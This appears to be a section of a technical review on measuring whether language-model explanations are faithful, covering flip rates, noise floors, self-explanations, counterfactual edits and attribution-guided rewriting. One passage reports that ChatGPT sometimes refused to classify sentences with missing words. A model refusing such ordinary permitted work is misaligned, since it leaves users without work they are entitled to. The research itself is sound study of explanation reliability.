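$$p(y) = \frac{q(y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y')}$$

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, get label probabilities from Llama and Qwen models this way. The division discards the labels' total probability. Suppose that after erasure "positive" has a probability of 0.01, "negative" has 0.03, and nearly all the rest goes to openings such as "There is no review". The formula gives 0.25 and 0.75, so the test records a flip to "negative" even though the model would almost never have written that answer.

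Many commercial models return only text. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to write a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. These confidences were too coarse to measure the effect of removing one word from a long sentence. Huang and colleagues blame the tests more than the model, since people couldn't report such small effects either.

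ChatGPT also sometimes refused to classify sentences with missing words, so it was told to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, instead allow the model to answer "unknown". They replace the important words with "REDACTED" and warn the model that words may be missing. They count an explanation as faithful if the model can then no longer classify the text.

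The flip rate can depend heavily on how one counts answers such as "unknown". Suppose that after erasure 80 of 100 reviews keep their label, 8 get the opposite label and 12 get "unknown". The flip rate is 8% if "unknown" counts as no change, 20% if it counts as a change, and about 9% if those reviews are left out. Counting "unknown" as a change makes sense when testing whether the erasure removed the evidence. But a model might answer "unknown" whenever the marker appears, so one should also replace random words with the marker and check how often the model still answers "unknown".

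Models don't reliably indicate that text is missing, even when the whole review is obscured. In a sentiment test in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), completely obscuring the reviews changed the label in only 50% of cases. Gemma-2B labeled all the obscured reviews negative, and Llama 3-8B generated a statement that the review was missing in only 19% of cases. Erasing all the text can flip a decision only if the original label differs from the one the model gives blank text. If a model like Gemma-2B had originally labeled half of the reviews positive, erasing everything would therefore give a flip rate of 50%, regardless of how the attribution method ranked the tokens.

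### Subtracting the noise floor

Generative models often pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so two runs of the same prompt can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Most of the studies below use temperature 0, but answers from a hosted model can still vary because rounding differences can depend on what else the hardware is processing.

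The noise floor is the share of decisions that change when one reruns the prompt with nothing removed. Suppose it is 4%, and erasing the top-ranked word changes 10% of decisions. Among 1,000 reviews, 100 decisions change, but about 40 would probably have changed anyway, so only the excess of about 60 is evidence that the erasure had an effect.

Plain subtraction slightly understates the effect, because noise can also reverse a real flip. Let $b$ be the noise floor, $r$ the observed flip rate and $f$ the share of decisions that the erasure itself flips. With two labels, and noise that affects all texts equally and independently,

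$$r = f(1-b) + (1-f)b, \qquad f = \frac{r-b}{1-2b}$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.06/0.92, or 6.5%. Real noise varies from review to review, though. If the model answers "positive" to a review 99% of the time, two runs disagree 2% of the time, but if it answers "positive" 55% of the time, they disagree about half the time.

With sampled answers, the extra changes may occur without any review getting a new most likely label. Suppose the model answers "positive" with a probability of 0.98 for every full review and 0.92 after the top word is removed. Two runs on a full review disagree 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.9% of the time. A run on the full review and a run on the shortened one disagree 0.98 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 9.7% of the time. These figures are nearly the same as before, but "positive" is still by far the most likely answer for every review, full or shortened.

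Running each prompt several times and taking the majority answer separates the two cases. With three runs, the noise floor in this example falls to 0.2% and the flip rate to 1.9%. If the most likely label had changed for 6.5% of the reviews, the flip rate would have stayed near 6.5%.

A random control is still necessary, because the noise floor doesn't include the effect of losing a word. If reruns change 4% of decisions, erasing a random word changes 7% and erasing the top-ranked word changes 10%, then the ranking accounts for only 3 points. Small samples can't detect such differences. With 100 reviews in each condition, the 6-point difference between 4% and 10% has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

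### Words that the model names itself

A generative model can also produce the attribution itself. The tester asks the model which words mattered most, erases those words and checks whether the decision changes. This takes one or two prompts, while leave-one-out needs one run per word.

Huang and colleagues tested such self-explanations on film reviews. ChatGPT scored the words before giving its label in one version and after giving it in another. They also tried asking only for the most important words, since a list of decimal scores is unnatural to write. They compared the answers with leave-one-out and LIME, using the two flip scores, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a rank correlation. The self-explanations did about as well as the other methods but ranked the words quite differently.

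Similar test scores for such different rankings could mean that the reviews contained several equally good sets of words, or that the tests were too coarse to separate good rankings from bad ones. ChatGPT's attribution scores were also coarse. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to both "entertainment" and "education" and 0.5 to both "Offers" and "rare". The single-token flip rate then depends on which of the two words tied at 0.75 one erases.

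Madsen and colleagues tested three kinds of self-explanation. The model could list the important words for a program to redact, redact them itself, or make a small edit that should produce the opposite label. The model then classified the changed text in a new chat session, because it may give the opposite label simply because it has just seen a request for one. They also used only texts that the model had classified correctly. A model that had mistaken a positive review for a negative one could respond to a request for a negative version by returning the review unchanged, and it would pass. The drawback is that the test leaves out the model's mistakes.

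The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, edits were faithful only on film reviews, and word lists only on a set of simple reasoning questions and on judging whether one text follows from another. Madsen and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. They acknowledge that a failure is weaker evidence than a success, since a different prompt might have worked. But they consider even one failing prompt a serious problem, because ordinary users ask in many different ways.

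A model can pass the test without any access to its own workings. Madsen and colleagues point out that if a model imitates people well both when it classifies and when it explains, its explanations will agree with its classifications. One could test for this by erasing the words that one model names from another model's input. If this flips the second model's decisions as often as erasing the words it names itself, the explanations probably reflect common knowledge about the task.

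Edits have much higher flip rates than erasures, but they also add evidence. In the sentiment test with obscured reviews, the two larger models flipped at least 94% of their own decisions by rewriting part of the review, far more than were flipped by hiding all of it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the larger ones were much more likely to write edits that flipped their own predictions. This may be partly because larger models are better at writing convincing negative reviews.

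### The decision-changing rate

Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, combine the two approaches by having the model list the words important to its classification and then rewrite only those words. They replace each listed word with a mask and prompt the model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment reverses. A review scores 1 if the model gives the new text a different label and 0 otherwise. The decision-changing rate is the average of these scores.

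They compared three ways of getting the important words:

- In direct prompting, the model classifies the review and lists its most important words in the same answer.
- In the parallel procedure, the model first writes a minimally edited review with the opposite sentiment. If the edit changes its label, it then sees both versions and names the words in the original that led to its decision.
- In the sequential procedure, the model lists its words directly, writes the edited review, and then keeps or revises the list.

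Both of the longer procedures fall back on direct prompting if the edited review doesn't change the label. Tan and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on 100 reviews each from Amazon (averaging 11 words), SST-2 (18 words) and IMDB (213 words). The table gives the decision-changing rate by number of named words.

| Model and procedure | Amazon, 1 word | Amazon, 3 words | SST-2, 1 word | SST-2, 3 words | IMDB, 3 words | IMDB, 5 words |
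|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, direct | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3, parallel | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3, sequential | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, parallel | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, sequential | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

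Counting the two-word results as well, the parallel procedure beat direct prompting in 11 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other 5. No gain was larger than 8 points, and the sequential procedure lost 8 points in one case. With 100 reviews, the standard error of such a difference is around 6 points, assuming independent samples. The comparisons also reuse the same reviews, so the 11 wins are weaker evidence than 11 independent wins would be. The Amazon prompts also differ in that the parallel procedure tells the model to avoid stop words (common words such as "the") and direct prompting doesn't.

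These rates are far higher than the single-token flip rates of earlier classifiers, but here too the new words add evidence for the other label. Tan and colleagues report no results for randomly chosen words, so we can't tell how much of the 0.82 rate for one word in an Amazon review comes from choosing the right word.

Text length and the choice of model also affect the flip rate. Three words make up 28% of an average Amazon review but only 1.4% of an IMDB review, where the remaining text can outweigh the new words. Llama 3 usually had a higher flip rate than GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3 being the weaker model, with decisions that are easier to sway, so its higher rate is not a sign that it gives better explanations.

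### Training a model to name the right word

Training a model on examples of good self-explanations might improve its own. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, generated such examples by leave-one-out. They trained Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, to give the top-ranked word when asked for the most important one. They trained other versions to redact that word or replace it with one that favors the runner-up label.

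Each version trained on 50,000 explanations and 10,000 ordinary instruction examples, the latter included to keep it from losing its other skills. The table gives the share of one-word explanations that changed the decision, before and after training, for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Kind of explanation | Sentiment of tweets | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
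| Naming the word | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redacting the word | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Replacing the word | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Seven of the nine scores rose. Training on the correct labels alone didn't have this effect. On tweets, it raised the score for naming the word only from 0.140 to 0.141.

For the tweets, which have only two labels, leave-one-out also gives an estimate of the highest possible score. In a sample of 1,000 training tweets, removing its top-ranked word flipped 30.4% of decisions. The trained model's 25.5% is close to this limit, although training may have changed the limit. At least two thirds of the decisions in that sample would not flip when any single word was removed, so no one-word explanation could have passed the test for them.

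As with task scaling, the flip rate may rise after training partly because the model flips more easily. When the 13-billion-parameter model was trained to name words, its accuracy fell on two of the three tasks, from 0.814 to 0.653 on sentence pairs and from 0.815 to 0.597 on news topics. Doi and colleagues judge that accuracy held up well enough, but a model that makes so many more errors may also assign lower probabilities to its answers. Redacting random words before and after training would show whether its decisions had become easier to flip.

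Some gains carried over to other kinds of explanation. On tweets, a model that had learned only to name words also got better at redacting and replacing them. This is limited evidence that it had learned which words its decisions depend on, and not just a format for answering. Any model that has learned to pick out "hate" and "love" can also redact or replace them. Doi and colleagues note that on news topics the same model picked words such as "Iraq" and "Google", so it wasn't repeating a fixed list. But a person who had never used the model would probably pick those words too.

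The gains from training carried over to new conditions best when the task was to name words. With no limit on the number of words it could list, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.234 on tweets before training and 0.435 after. Training on tweets also raised its scores by 0.072 on sentence pairs and 0.044 on news topics. Scores for redacting and replacing words improved little or not at all on tasks that weren't part of the training.

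### Edits guided by an attribution

Several systems give a language model a list of words marked as important and ask it to edit the text until the label flips. The editing model can add new evidence and change words that weren't on the list, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the listed words were important.

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FitCF*, take important words from attributions for a BERT classifier because they had found that words named by a language model were unreliable. For 64.5% of AG News articles, Llama 3-8B's list of important words included some that weren't in the text. FitCF first has a language model, the editor, rewrite a few example texts using BERT's important words, and keeps the rewrites that change BERT's label. The editor then sees these rewrites as examples when it edits the target text. The final test is whether the editor's own classification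 changes, so a success is only indirect evidence about an attribution for BERT.

The study's control omits the important words from the instructions for writing the examples. With Qwen 2.5-72B as the editor, this lowered the flip rate on AG News from 77.0% to 41.5% when the words came from plain gradients, but only from 45.0% to 40.7% for LIME and from 39.0% to 37.0% for SHAP. On SST-2, the rate fell by no more than 2.5 points for any method. Halving the number of examples had a larger effect, lowering the rate on AG News to between 13.5% and 18%.

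Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of the attributions and the quality of the edits. The correlation is based on only four attribution methods, and the flip rates on AG News don't fit it well. Plain gradients had the highest flip rate with Qwen 2.5-72B but a comprehensiveness of only 0.12, compared with 0.53 for both LIME and SHAP.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) use better controls in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*. In their system, iFlip, an editor model rewrites a text and a BERT classifier labels the result. If the label hasn't changed, the editor tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a written critique, or a list of the words that an attribution method ranks as most important to BERT. The attribution and the flip therefore concern the same classifier. The controls were no feedback, random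 words, and the lowest-ranked words. The table gives the share of labels flipped with OLMo 2-7B as the editor, for two of the four attribution methods. SNLI has two columns because the editor could change either sentence of a pair.

| Words given to the editor | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, first sentence | SNLI, second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.964 | 0.742 | 0.508 | 0.778 |
| Random words | 0.970 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.764 |
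| Highest by SHAP | 0.968 | 0.802 | 0.587 | 0.760 |
| Lowest by SHAP | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.612 | 0.780 |
| Highest by gradient times input | 0.976 | 0.773 | 0.624 | 0.782 |
| Lowest by gradient times input | 0.968 | 0.758 | 0.593 | 0.760 |

Random words did as well as the top-ranked ones or better. Averaged over the four columns, random words flipped 80% of labels, while the top-ranked words flipped 78% across all four attribution methods and the lowest-ranked words 77%. In the 16 comparisons between top-ranked and lowest-ranked words, the top-ranked words won nine, lost six and tied one. On IMDB the editor succeeded 96% of the time with no feedback, so an attribution could raise the success rate by at most four percentage points.

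Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect was weak because the editors often ignored the list and rephrased whole sentences. The top-ranked words did reduce the number of edits by 11% compared with the lowest-ranked ones, so the attributions may have been somewhat informative. But iFlip's high success rates mostly measure how well a language model can rewrite a text when it has several tries. Testing the attributions would require letting the editor change only the listed words, allowing the same number of changes to random words, and comparing the two flip rates.

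### When the explanation flips

Some papers report a "flip rate" that measures changes in the explanation rather than in the decision. Zhang and colleagues make small changes to a text, such as typos, deleted words or a translation into German and back, and check whether the top-ranked word stays the same. Suppose "wonderful" ranks first in the example review, and a typo in "plot" moves "acting" to the top. This counts as a flip even if the classifier still labels the review positive. A lower rate is better here because it means the explanation is more stable.

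Leave-one-out ranked words in 64,800 cases, covering six models and three datasets. The top-ranked word changed in 47.0% of cases for the encoders (BERT and RoBERTa) and in 12.5% for the decoders (Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters). But on average, the encoders kept the same label at least 99% of the time, and the decoders at least 96%.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading. They also note that the decoders were far larger than the encoders, so size may explain the difference between them. Some of the flips may be correct, because a faithful attribution has to put another word first when the top-ranked word is deleted. Deleting words caused most of the encoders' flips, with a flip rate of 83.4%, while replacing words with synonyms gave only about 3%. Their formula compares the positions of the top words, so if they applied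 it literally, deleting an earlier word would count as a flip even when the top-ranked word stayed the same.

The rule for ties could also favor the decoders, because it ranks the leftmost of equally scored words first. If a model is so confident that removing any single word leaves its rounded probability the same, the first word of the text ranks first both before and after the change. The explanation would then look stable even though it contains no information.

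### Decisions that flip by construction

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) defines a "pivotal flip rate" for systems that match patients to clinical trials. The system names the conditions that its decision depends on, such as the stage of a cancer. An evaluator then changes those facts in the patient's record, rather than erasing words, and checks whether the decision changes. For example, if a trial accepts only stage IV patients, the evaluator changes the recorded stage from III to IV.

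The paper's own system, VERDICT, uses language models to translate the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical formulas. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then determines whether the patient is eligible. To find the pivotal conditions, a second solver searches for the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision, so the pivotal flip rate is 1 by construction.

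That guarantee covers only the formulas. If a language model misreads "no prior chemotherapy" in the record, the solver gives a consistent explanation of the wrong facts. VERDICT's rate of 1 is not directly comparable with the rates for ordinary language-model matchers, which ranged from 26.6% to 65.0% and were measured on rewritten patient records. One language model made the changes, another checked them, and the matcher then read the new record. A clinician who reviewed a sample judged about 80% of the rewritten records valid, so faulty records may have affected the matchers' rates.

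The low rates don't necessarily mean the stated reasons were false. All the tested cases were rejections, and one unmet requirement is enough to reject a patient. If a patient is too young and also takes a forbidden drug, a matcher that mentions only the age has given a real reason, but correcting the age won't make the patient eligible. Asking one matcher to list every change needed for eligibility raised its rate from 48.9% to 57.7%. Incomplete lists may explain some of the failures, but even with that prompt, more than 40% of the rejections stood after the listed problems were corrected.
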